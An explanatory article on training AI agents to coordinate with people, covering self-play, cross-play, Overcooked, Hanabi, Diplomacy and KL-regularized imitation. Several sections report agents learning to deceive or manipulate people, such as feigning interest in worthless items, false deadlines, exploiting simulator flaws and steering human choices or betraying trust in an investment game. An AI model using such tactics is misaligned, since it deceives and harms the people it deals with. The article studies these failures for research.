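# Human-regularized and population-based training for agents that work with people

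## Why agents trained with copies or models of people fail with real people

Human-AI coordination is the study of how artificial agents can act well alongside people they do not control, such as teammates in a game, other drivers, counterparts in a negotiation, or users of an assistant. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. This often takes millions of attempts, far more than volunteers would sit through, so developers train their agents with substitutes for people. The easiest substitute to obtain is a copy of the agent itself. Another is a model fitted to recordings of human behaviour. An agent trained with either can score very well in training and still do badly with the first real person it meets.

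### Two people in a corridor

The problem appears even in a very small task. Two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor, and each can step to their own left or right. If both step right or both step left, they pass, and each receives a reward of 1. Otherwise they bump into each other, and each receives 0. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. Here it is a single number, the probability *p* of stepping right.

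Self-play trains an agent by having it play with copies of itself. Suppose the agent starts by stepping right with probability *p*, slightly above one half. With a copy as its partner, stepping right earns *p* on average and stepping left earns 1 − *p*, so right is slightly better. The next version of the agent and its copy both step right more often, which makes right better still. After enough rounds, both always step right and the score is perfect. If *p* had started slightly below one half, both would end up always stepping left, with the same perfect score. Each outcome is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which works only if both sides follow it.

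In a building where 70% of people step left, the agent that always steps right gets past 30% of them. A best response is the policy that earns the most reward with a given partner or set of partners. Here, it is to step left every time, which succeeds with 70% of people. Finding it takes some knowledge of the people in the building, because the rules of the task don't indicate which side to choose.

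One way to get that knowledge is to record people and train an imitation policy to predict what they did, a method also called behavioural cloning. With good data, the imitation policy steps left 70% of the time. If it were deployed as the agent, it would avoid a collision in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of encounters. An agent that trained with the imitation policy as its partner and learned a best response to it would avoid a collision in 70%. But if the recordings came from another building, where most people step right, the agent would learn to always step right and would do no better here than the agent trained with its own copy.

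### Why self-play is sound in chess and unsound in the corridor

Self-play made its name in chess, Go and poker, which are two-player zero-sum games: whatever one side gains, the other loses. For such games there is a strong guarantee. By the minimax theorem, as *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) recounts, every finite two-player zero-sum game has an optimal strategy, possibly a randomized one, that secures a certain value no matter what the opponent does. Writing *u*(π, σ) for the average payoff of policy π against an opponent's policy σ, the theorem is

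max over π of min over σ of *u*(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of *u*(π, σ) = *v*.

The left side is the most a player can secure if the opponent always finds the most damaging reply. The middle is the lowest result the opponent can hold that player to. If neither seat has an advantage, *v* is an even result, so a player using the optimal strategy cannot lose on average. The two optimal policies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that well-designed self-play algorithms converge to such an equilibrium without any human data.

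The corridor becomes a game of this kind if one person wants to get past and the other wants to block. A walker who picks a side by tossing a fair coin then gets through half the time without knowing anything about the blocker, who could be a copy, a stranger or someone who always stands on the left.

This does not hold in cooperative games. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) explain the difference in *The Hanabi Challenge* in terms of equilibria. In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibria are interchangeable, so each player can play its part of a different equilibrium without changing anyone's payoff. In the cooperative corridor, "both right" and "both left" are also equilibria, but the players collide if one follows the first and the other follows the second. A player can still secure a worst-case guarantee by tossing a coin, which gets it past anybody half the time, but this guarantee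 is worth little because it gives up everything that coordination could add.

An agent that expects perfect play can gain from a person's mistake when the two compete, but lose from it when they cooperate. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent takes the branch on which a perfect opponent would hold it to 3 points. The human opponent makes a mistake, and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent takes the branch worth 8 points if its partner then chooses well. The partner makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst result available.

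Agents trained with copies of themselves also encounter less varied behavior in cooperative games than in zero-sum games. In a zero-sum game, each new version earns reward by exploiting its opponent, so the opponents keep changing. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that in a cooperative game, once two copies find a convention that works, neither gains by trying anything else. The copies stop varying their behavior, and the agent never sees how a different kind of partner might act.

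Even in the games it covers, the guarantee holds only for an exact equilibrium, and in large games self-play finds only an approximation. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA that beat top human players at a two-player version of the board game Diplomacy. They then trained opponents solely to defeat DORA, and the best of these won about 90% of its games against it.

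### Cross-play, and two games that show the gap

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, as in the original corridor. In a mixed-motive game, their interests partly agree and partly conflict, as when a buyer and a seller both want a deal but at different prices. Much of the evidence on what self-play does outside two-player zero-sum games comes from two games, one of each kind.

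Hanabi is a common-payoff card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. They try to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of a limited supply of tokens to give a hint, which points out all of a teammate's cards of one colour or one rank. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero under the published rules, though some researchers let the group keep its points. There are too few hints to identify every card, so good players infer more from a teammate's choice of hint, using conventions about what that choice means.

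Diplomacy is a mixed-motive game in which seven players, each starting with a few units on a map of Europe, compete for 34 supply centres. A player who holds 18 wins. All players issue their orders simultaneously, and a unit can support another player's unit as well as its owner's, so progress nearly always takes temporary alliances even though only one player can win outright. Players negotiate in conversation in the full game, but in the "no-press" version they can signal only through their moves. In the experiments reported here, players who draw usually share the points in proportion to the squares of their centre counts. Seven equally good players would average one seventh of the points, or 14.3%.

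Testing an agent with people is slow, so researchers often begin with cross-play, in which they train several agents separately by the same method and pair agents from different runs. In the corridor, each run of self-play would be equally likely to settle on left or right, so agents from different runs would pass each other half the time, although each agent always passes its own copy. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, call cross-play a "cheap proxy" for zero-shot coordination with people, which means cooperating with a partner never met in training and with no time to practise together. An agent that cannot work with agents from other runs of the same method is unlikely to do better with a stranger.

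In Hanabi, the self-play agents that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their training partners but 2.52 with agents from other training runs. In one mismatched pair, the first agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took the hint to mean "play your second card". Bard and colleagues had earlier found that separately trained agents scored barely above zero together.

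Diplomacy allows a cleaner comparison, because the same training method can run on a two-player and a seven-player version of almost the same rules. In the two-player game, DORA took 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, a single DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent built on human data, scored 11%, below an equal share of about 14%. A single SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%. DORA also did poorly with separately trained versions of itself. One agent from either of two training runs scored between 3% and 8% when it played with six from the other. DORA had learned to play very well, but in a way that nobody else shared. When Bakhtin and colleagues later entered it in a tournament with people, it averaged 13% over 50 games and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five. It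 therefore earned roughly an equal share against people in the seven-player game, although it had beaten experts in the two-player game.

Seven-player Diplomacy is formally zero-sum, since the players divide a fixed total, but the guarantee does not hold with more than two players because any two of them can gain together at a third's expense. More computing power would not restore it. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example: an agent that learned from scratch in a cooperative game with free-form messages would almost certainly not end up using English, however long it trained.

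### Overcooked, and what a model of people adds

The central experiment with real people uses Carroll and colleagues' simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two chefs share a small grid kitchen. They must put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. A chef can move in four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. The game has five kitchens, which pose different problems. For example, Cramped Room is so small that the chefs collide, and in Forced Coordination neither chef can complete a soup alone.

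The researchers first recorded pairs of people playing and kept between 12 and 17 games per kitchen. They split the recordings in two and fitted an imitation policy to each half. They used one policy as a training partner and the other as a stand-in for a human at test time, so that no agent was tested with the same model it had trained with.

The study then compared several kinds of agent. The first was trained by self-play. The second came from population-based training, where here three agents practised with one another and the weakest was periodically replaced with an altered copy of the best. The third was the imitation policy. The fourth, the human-aware agent, learned by reinforcement learning with the imitation policy as its partner. In four of the five kitchens, this agent first needed a period of self-play. Without it, the agent tended to collect the shared reward while its competent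 partner did the cooking, and never learned to play well itself.

In simulation, the self-play and population-trained agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. With the stand-in human, they struggled to match even the plain imitation policy, and the human-aware agent clearly beat both. Human slowness explains only part of their drop in score, because an agent trained directly with the stand-in scored far higher with it.

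Carroll and colleagues tested the agents with 60 people recruited on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant played all five kitchens with just one of three agents (self-play, population-trained or human-aware). The human-aware agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the remaining two. The overall effect of agent type was statistically significant (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), as was the human-aware agent's lead over the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained agent (p < .01). In some kitchens, the human-aware agent and a person also did better than two people playing together.

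These results leave out 41 games. Some were broken or cut short, and in many others the participant mostly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see where it would fail. When the uncooperative games were included, the lead over population-based training held, but the lead over self-play fell just short of significance (p = .06). People who test an agent's limits are users too, so the second analysis deserves as much attention as the first.

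The self-play agents often failed in mundane ways. In Asymmetric Advantages, a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and waited for the human to deliver soup from it while the human was filling the other. In Coordination Ring, where the chefs circulate around a central counter, they moved in only one direction and kept colliding with the human until the human gave way. The human-aware agent used both pots and could either lead or follow.

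People also made up for some of the agents' faults. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always carried soup out by the same route, even when someone was standing in it, and participants learned to keep clear. Carroll and colleagues suspect that human-aware training had a smaller advantage with people than in simulation because real partners could adapt to the agents, unlike the stand-in human used in simulation. A respectable team score may therefore hide a lot of adapting by the person.

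Using a model of people can cause other failures. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the imitation policy matched people's play poorly, and the human-aware agent had no clear lead. In one of the two positions in Asymmetric Advantages, the human-aware agent learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner. Carroll and colleagues also tried an agent that planned ahead by search instead of learning. It did well when it had its partner's exact policy, but with an imitation policy fitted to the other half of the recordings, it often got stuck in a loop and earned little or nothing for the rest of the game.

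### Is it the human data, or only the variety?

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. An imitation policy behaves more erratically than a self-play agent, so an agent trained with one encounters a wider range of situations. The human-aware agent may have benefited mainly from that range, rather than from its training partner's resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely, because population-based training should then have helped too, and it did not. They still proposed testing the idea by training one agent on many different kitchens to see whether self-play becomes viable.

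Later work supports the rival explanation more than the earlier work did. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents per kitchen and measured cross-play. They then repeated the training with one change, starting each practice game from a situation that had arisen when agents from different runs played together. Each agent still practised only with a copy of itself.

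| Kitchen | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play score after training from varied starting situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Most of the shortfall in the last three kitchens disappeared. The agents had failed together largely because a slightly different partner led them into situations they had never seen, and only partly because their conventions clashed. The first two rows are also a reason for caution about cross-play. Agents from separate runs work together perfectly in Cramped Room, but when Gessler and colleagues tried the agents that Carroll's group had put online, they failed even in that kitchen once a human left plates on several counters. Although failing a cross-play test is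 strong evidence against an agent, passing one is only weak evidence in its favour, because runs of the same algorithm can share weaknesses that people will find at once.

Jha and colleagues trained agents by self-play across many kitchens, using a generator that can produce about 10<sup>17</sup> solvable layouts. With human partners, these agents scored higher than population-trained agents, and participants rated them above all the alternatives as collaborators. So self-play can produce a decent partner for people without any human data if the tasks vary enough.

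Training on varied tasks does not remove conventions, though. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simple game in which two agents must meet at one of two goals. With new partners and new goal positions, agents trained by self-play on varied layouts scored about half as much as agents trained with both varied layouts and varied partners. In Overcooked, 73 people played with six kinds of agent in two kitchens, and the agent trained with both kinds of variety scored highest with them.

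Researchers can train a better partner for people by using data on how people behave or variation among artificial partners, and Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) compare the two in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. Human data can supply a training partner, as in Carroll's kitchens, or an anchor policy that the agent is penalized for departing from. Fictitious co-play relies on variation instead, training an agent with many self-play agents saved at different stages of their learning. In the corridor, recordings can teach an agent that people in this building step left, if someone has made the recordings and the habit hasn't changed since. Practice with partners who step either way can teach it to watch which way the other person starts to move and adjust to that.

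## Conventions, partner-specific exploits and human weaknesses

An agent that scores well in training may have learned to do its task, but it may also have learned behavior that works only because of who its partner was. That behavior can be a convention, a partner-specific exploit, or a tactic that exploits a weakness people share. Developers need to distinguish these because a training method that removes one can leave another in place or even encourage it.

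### How to tell them apart

Following a convention, such as always stepping right in the corridor, is not a mistake for either side, because the best reply to someone who always steps right is to step right too. Cross-play tests for conventions by replacing an agent's partner with another trained agent. If each agent does well with its own copy but the two do badly together, they have probably learned different conventions, although unfamiliar situations can also cause this, as they did in Overcooked.

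A partner-specific exploit is behaviour that earns reward from a flaw in one training partner and fails with others. The partner is making a mistake and would earn more by responding differently. For example, a simulated buyer might agree to any price after reading an odd string of words. Researchers can test for an exploit by swapping in another partner model, ideally one built from different data. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), a customer-service agent kept its high score with the language model that had played its users in training, but did worse with a different model as training went on.

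Reinforcement learning is good at finding such flaws, because an error in the agent's favour raises the reward just as real skill does. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes a case with no partner. The researchers fitted simulators to 10,000 rows of recorded walking, none of which contained a fall. Policies trained in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of practice episodes, but in all 80 episodes when physics replaced the learned simulator. Recordings of people have similar gaps. People who negotiate with each other rarely write nonsense, so a model fitted to their conversations has few examples of how people respond to nonsense.

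A tactic can also work because people share a weakness. Many buyers will accept a worse price if the seller falsely claims that the offer ends tonight. Such a weakness can come from a sensible habit, such as believing stated deadlines when most of them are real. Swapping partner models won't reveal this tactic, because any model that imitates people well will respond to it as they do. Evaluators need to try it on people and measure what they lose compared with similar people who deal with an agent that doesn't use it. Without that comparison, they can't distinguish a false deadline from a good argument, because both keep working when the partner changes and both raise the agent's score.

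### An invented example

Suppose a selling agent and a buyer must agree on how to split 10 points, or both get nothing. The agent can make a fair offer, use a nonsense phrase that happens to confuse its simulated buyer, or invent a deadline. The numbers below are made up.

| Seller's approach | Simulated buyer: seller's points / buyer's points | Real person: seller's points / buyer's points |
|---|---|---|
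| Fair offer | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| Nonsense phrase | 9 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| False deadline | 8 / 2 | 7 / 3 |

An agent that trains with this simulator learns to use the phrase, which earns 9 points. The phrase earns nothing with real people, and the developer soon notices that nobody is buying. The developer records how people react to it and improves the simulator so that the phrase fails there too. The false deadline now earns the most points, so the agent switches to it.

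With real people, the agent's score rises from 0 to 7. A developer who measures only that score would consider the more realistic simulator a clear success. The buyers are also better off, with 3 points instead of none. The harm appears only in comparison with the fair offer, which would have given them 5.

A little more realism is enough to make the agent switch from the phrase to the deadline. If the phrase works on the simulator in a fraction *q* of conversations and the rest end without a deal, it earns 9*q* on average, so the deadline, at 8 points, becomes the better choice once *q* drops below 8/9. Further realism doesn't bring the agent back to fair offers. With a perfect simulator, the deadline would earn 7 points, as it does with people, which is still more than the 5 from a fair offer. The agent would have reason to make a fair offer only if enough people resisted the deadline and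 the simulator reproduced their resistance. If a fraction *r* of buyers recognised the lie and walked away, the deadline would average 7(1 − *r*), which is less than 5 once *r* exceeds 2/7, or about 29%.

### A negotiating agent from 2017

All three problems have counterparts in an early experiment at Facebook's AI laboratory. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents to bargain with people in written English. Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls and discuss who should get what. Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points. If the players agree, each scores the value of their share. Otherwise, both score zero.

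The researchers recorded 5,808 negotiations between people and trained an imitation policy on them. It wrote fluent messages but gave in too easily. They then tried two methods to make it bargain for points, reinforcement learning and planning. In planning, the agent drafted ten possible messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the message with the best average result.

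When the researchers let both negotiators learn at once, the agents drifted away from human language. Facebook's blog post about the work, *Deal or no deal*, describes them as developing their own language. This language was a convention in the sense used here. The reward depended on the deal, so any code that both agents understood would work as well as English.

As a remedy, the learning agent practised with a fixed copy of the imitation policy, which could not learn a new code with it. After every four reinforcement learning updates, the agent also received one update that trained it to predict human dialogue, which kept its language close to the recordings. On human messages that the agent had not seen in training, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

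The fixed partner had flaws of its own, however, as the agents' results with it and with people suggest.

| Agent | Agent's score with the imitation policy | Agent's score with people | People's score | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
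| Both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Against the simulated partner, the agent that combined both methods scored almost 3 points more than the imitation policy. Against people, it scored no higher overall, and its human partners scored 1.6 points less than the imitation policy's did. It scored 8.0 points when it reached a deal, compared with 6.2 for the imitation policy, but it lost that advantage because many of its negotiations failed. As Lewis and colleagues point out, it scored higher than its human partners, but mainly because it lowered their score.

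Part of the gap came from tactics that suited the simulated partner. The agents tended to keep rephrasing the same demand. The imitation policy often gave in, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing. The agents also annoyed people by starting messages with "I agree" or "Deal" and then making a counter-offer. The researchers attribute this to the recordings, where such words usually came at the end of a negotiation and partners rarely kept bargaining after them, so the agents learned to expect that the words would help their offers succeed. This tactic resembles the nonsense phrase, but it uses ordinary English.

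Another tactic worked on people. In many negotiations, the agent pretended to want an item that was worthless to it so that it could later give the item up as a concession. In the published example, only the two hats had value to the agent, at 5 points each. It first offered the person the ball in return for everything else. When the person refused, the agent asked for just the hats and let the person have the rest. It got all 10 points available to it, and the person got 6. Nobody had programmed this behaviour, which Facebook called "an effective negotiating tactic that people use regularly". The remedy for drifting language did not prevent it, because the agent could feign interest while still using normal English.

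The experiment doesn't show how much feigned interest lowers people's scores, because Lewis and colleagues did not count how often it occurred or compare it with honest bargaining by an otherwise identical agent. Stubbornness and failed deals also contributed to people's lower scores.

Later language models don't necessarily bargain this hard. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had copies of a 2025 language model negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty. Agents that received a ranking of the other side's priorities described those priorities accurately in their reasoning, but often made concessions without getting enough in return. When only the seller had this information, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse. The researchers only prompted these models and did not train them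 on the payoffs. Lewis and colleagues' agents were also too accommodating before they were trained for points. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) does train on payoffs. It warns that practice against one fixed opponent may teach tactics specific to that opponent, and it leaves tests with people to future work.

### Tactics that carry over from a model to people

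Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained agents to steer people's choices and measured how well they succeeded. In one task, a participant repeatedly chose between two squares, and each choice produced either a reward or nothing. Before each choice, the agent decided which squares would give a reward. The agent was rewarded when the participant picked one particular square, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply put more rewards on the target.

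The agent practised on a model fitted to the choices of 484 people. It learned to place payments on the target square when the participant was likely to choose it, and to use up the other square's payments when the participant was unlikely to see them. The model chose the target 76.4% of the time, and 157 new people chose it 70% of the time. Because the two squares had equal payments, about 50% would be expected without steering.

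The researchers also trained a second agent on Q-learning, a simple algorithm that estimates the value of each choice from past rewards, and tested each agent with the other's training partner. The second agent got Q-learning to choose the target about 73% of the time and the human model to choose it 58% of the time. The agent trained on the human model got Q-learning to choose the target only 55% of the time. The partner swap alone would suggest that both agents had learned partner-specific exploits, yet one of them worked on people. A tactic that fails with a new partner model may still be a danger to people if that model is less like them than the old one. The new partner therefore has to be another good model of people, and even then the swap can't replace a test with people.

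A second task shows the same thing in a mixed-motive game. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest any number of them with the agent. The experimenter tripled the investment, and the agent decided how much to pay back. An agent rewarded for its own earnings repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another agent by the same method but rewarded it for keeping the two sides' earnings equal. It repaid more, and the earnings ended up closer together. Both agents had practised on the same model of people, so the difference came from the reward. The results establish that an agent can learn a manipulative tactic from a model of people and use it successfully on people it has never met. They don't indicate how often ordinary training produces such tactics, because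 the researchers had set out to build agents that steer people.

### Why shared rewards hide the problem

Much of the evidence on training agents to work with people comes from Hanabi and Overcooked, which are common-payoff games. Such games can reveal clashing conventions and partner-specific exploits, but they can't show an agent profiting at a person's expense, because both receive the same reward. In the invented sale, if both sides received the combined total, a fair offer and a false deadline would each earn the agent 10 points with people, so it would gain nothing by lying.

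Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, varied this directly in a version of Deal or No Deal. If the agent's share is worth *X* to the agent and the partner's share is worth *Y* to the partner, the agent's reward is

*R* = *X* + λ*Y*.

Setting λ to 0 gives the original game. Setting it to 1 gives a common-payoff game, in which both players receive the total. With λ = −1 the game is strictly competitive, because each player's gain is the other's loss. Moving one point from the partner to the agent changes the agent's reward by 1 − λ, which is 1 in the original game, 2 in the strictly competitive game and 0 in the common-payoff game.

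Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, by having it negotiate with itself and learn from the conversations that scored above average. With people, its average score rose from 4.6 to 11.6 in the common-payoff version and from 0.8 to 4.9 in the original. Its human partners gained equally in the common-payoff version, where both sides receive the same score. In the original, the increase could have come from better deals for both sides or from a larger share for the agent. Better deals probably explain much of it, since 77% of its negotiations with people ended in agreement, up from 13%, and the researchers saw no sign that self-play had taught the model negotiating tactics.

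Even in a common-payoff game, the guarantee covers only what the score measures. In Overcooked, the score counts soups but not the effort people put into working around an agent's faults.

### Manipulation, persuasion and bluffing

An agent can gain points at a person's expense without manipulating them. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) identify four considerations that definitions of manipulation draw on: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it does so intentionally, whether the influence is hidden, and whether it causes harm. On their account, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they willingly accept it and coercion if they don't. Manipulation generally depends on the person not fully realising what is going on.

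By this standard, a seller who says an offer ends tonight is giving the buyer useful information and a good reason to hurry if the deadline is real, but is manipulating the buyer if it is false. The wording and the effect on the sale may be identical in both cases, so neither a transcript nor a score is enough to tell them apart.

Checking for false statements won't catch every case either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells them about real recent crashes. Secrecy isn't a perfect guide. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) cites guilt trips, which can work even when the target sees what the other person is doing. An agent that tells a customer it will suffer if they leave is applying pressure openly. Conversely, a graphic picture on a cigarette packet works on the emotions and may tell smokers nothing new, yet few would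 call it clear manipulation. A tutoring program that chooses exercises to change what a student believes about mathematics isn't manipulating the student, who came for that.

Bluffing is deceptive but often acceptable. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Its examples include Pluribus, a poker agent that bluffed people into folding, and Cicero, an agent that negotiates with people in Diplomacy. This definition helps identify what an agent can do, but whether the deception is acceptable depends on what people have agreed to. Poker players know that their opponents may bluff, are free to bluff in return, and have agreed to the stakes. A shopping assistant that used the same skill on a customer who asked for advice would be manipulating them, because the customer has not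 agreed to be bluffed.

In Deal or No Deal, the agent's feigned interest lies somewhere between these cases. The instructions told players to get as many points as they could, and people bluffed too. In the printed example, the person turned down the ball, saying it wouldn't give them anything, although it was worth 2 points to them. But the researchers had told participants that they were bargaining with another person, so the participants had not agreed to face a machine trained to win.

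Whether that person lost anything depends on what their score is compared with. Their 6 points equalled the average that people had scored with each other in the recordings. If the two sides had taken one hat each and the person had kept everything else, the person would have scored 8 points and the agent 5. Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe the same difficulty in measuring harm generally, because it requires estimating what would have happened otherwise, and the choice of alternative is partly a value judgement. Researchers can at least fix that choice before an experiment, for example by randomly assigning some participants to an agent that bargains just as hard but doesn't feign interest in items worth nothing to it.

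## Penalizing departure from human behaviour

In Deal or No Deal, an agent trained by imitation was too accommodating, and one trained for points drove people away. A compromise is to let an agent pursue reward but penalize it for departing from an anchor policy, usually an imitation policy. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to chess, Go, Diplomacy and Hanabi. The method is known as piKL, after the KL divergence that measures the departure.

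### Why an imitation policy plays worse than the people it copies

Imitation policies often play much worse than the people they imitate, though one that predicted people perfectly would play as well as they do. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on two-player Hanabi games with an average score of 15.88 out of 25. The policy averaged 8.81 when it played with a copy of itself.

Part of the shortfall comes from chance errors. An imitation policy spreads a little probability over many bad actions, so sampling from those probabilities will eventually produce one. A policy with a 1% chance of a disastrous action on each turn will take at least one in 45% of 60-turn games. When the Hanabi policy always took its most probable action instead, its average score rose to 19.72, higher than that of the people in the recordings. Favouring the most probable action also filters out the mistakes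 of individual players. This may be why the weakest versions of Maia, a family of chess policies that each imitate players of one skill level, appear to play better than the people they copy.

The strongest version of Maia has the opposite problem. It imitates players rated 1900 to 1999 on Elo, the standard measure of chess strength, but plays hundreds of points below them. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar gap for Allie, a policy trained on 91 million human games. Against people rated above 2400, Allie scored only 11%, although it was set to play at its opponent's level. Chance errors don't explain all of this, since a version that always played its most probable move still lost 75% of its games against them.

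These policies lack planning. Strong players work out what will happen after a move before they make it, while an imitation policy chooses a move without looking ahead. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) measured how much this matters by giving a model of human play the results of a chess engine's search. For players rated above 3000 in fast games, the model's accuracy in predicting moves rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. For players rated between 2500 and 2800, the fit to human moves improved by less than 1%.

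Planning for reward alone produces moves that people wouldn't make. Jacob and colleagues found that KataGo, a leading Go program, chose the same move as professional players in only 35% to 43% of positions, while a policy they trained to imitate people did so in 57.8%. The penalty is meant to let an agent plan while still choosing moves that resemble people's.

### The penalty and the best policy under it

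Let τ(*a*) be the probability that the anchor policy gives to action *a* in some situation, and π(*a*) the probability that the agent gives to it. The KL divergence of the agent's policy from the anchor is

KL(π‖τ) = Σ π(*a*) log[π(*a*) / τ(*a*)],

where the sum runs over all available actions and log is the natural logarithm. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. In the corridor where 70% of people step left, an agent that always steps left has a divergence of log(1/0.7), or 0.36. One that always steps right has a divergence of log(1/0.3), or 1.20, because it does something that people do less often.

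The piKL objective subtracts this divergence from the expected reward. If *Q*(*a*) is the average reward that action *a* earns given how everyone else behaves, the agent maximizes

*U*(π) = Σ π(*a*)*Q*(*a*) − λ KL(π‖τ).

The penalty subtracts λ points of reward for each unit of divergence from the anchor. At λ = 0 the agent is trained only to maximize reward, and as λ grows its behaviour approaches the anchor.

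If the other players' policies are fixed, so that *Q* doesn't change, the best policy has a simple form:

π\*(*a*) = τ(*a*) exp[*Q*(*a*)/λ] / *Z*, where *Z* = Σ τ(*b*) exp[*Q*(*b*)/λ].

To see why, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives *Q*(*a*) = λ log[π\*(*a*)/τ(*a*)] + λ log *Z*. Putting this into the objective cancels the anchor and leaves

*U*(π) = λ log *Z* − λ KL(π‖π\*).

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the only optimal policy.

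Suppose people choose among three actions with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The actions are worth 0, 1 and 2 points respectively, so people choose the best one least often.

| Policy | Worth 0 | Worth 1 | Worth 2 | Average reward | Divergence from anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| λ = 10 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.002 |
| λ = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
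| λ = 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 2.79 |

The formula multiplies the odds of one action over another by exp(Δ/λ), where Δ is the first action's advantage in value. The best action is worth 2 points more than the most common one, so at λ = 1 its odds over that action rise by a factor of *e*², about 7.4, from 1 to 14 to roughly 1 to 2. Only the ratio of value to λ matters, so the same λ can have different effects in different games. Setting λ = 1 imposes a heavy penalty in a game scored from 0 to 1 and a light one in Hanabi, which is scored from 0 to 25.

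This form suits an agent that has to follow conventions. When several actions are about equally good, the exponential factors nearly cancel and the agent chooses among them as people do. When one action would be disastrous, its low value outweighs the anchor, even if people sometimes take it. The agent can therefore avoid human blunders while still following human conventions, provided its estimates of *Q* are accurate enough to tell them apart.

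The penalty for always taking an action *a* is λ log[1/τ(*a*)]. In the example, always taking the best action at λ = 1 would incur a penalty of 3.0 points and earn only 2, so the agent mixes actions instead. Because the penalty depends only on how common an action is, it is also small for a deceptive act that people often use.

An action that the anchor never takes incurs an infinite penalty, so a poor anchor can rule out good actions merely because they are missing from the recordings. Conversely, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy gives some probability to every action that has some probability under the anchor. An anchor whose behaviour varies too little causes problems even before it rules out any actions. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner and colleagues (2022) steadily reduced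 the variation in an anchor's actions while keeping their average the same. The penalties grew explosively, training became unstable, and the agent's rewards fell.

### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(π‖τ), which appears in the piKL objective, averages over what the agent does. KL(τ‖π) averages over what the anchor does:

KL(τ‖π) = Σ τ(*a*) log[τ(*a*) / π(*a*)].

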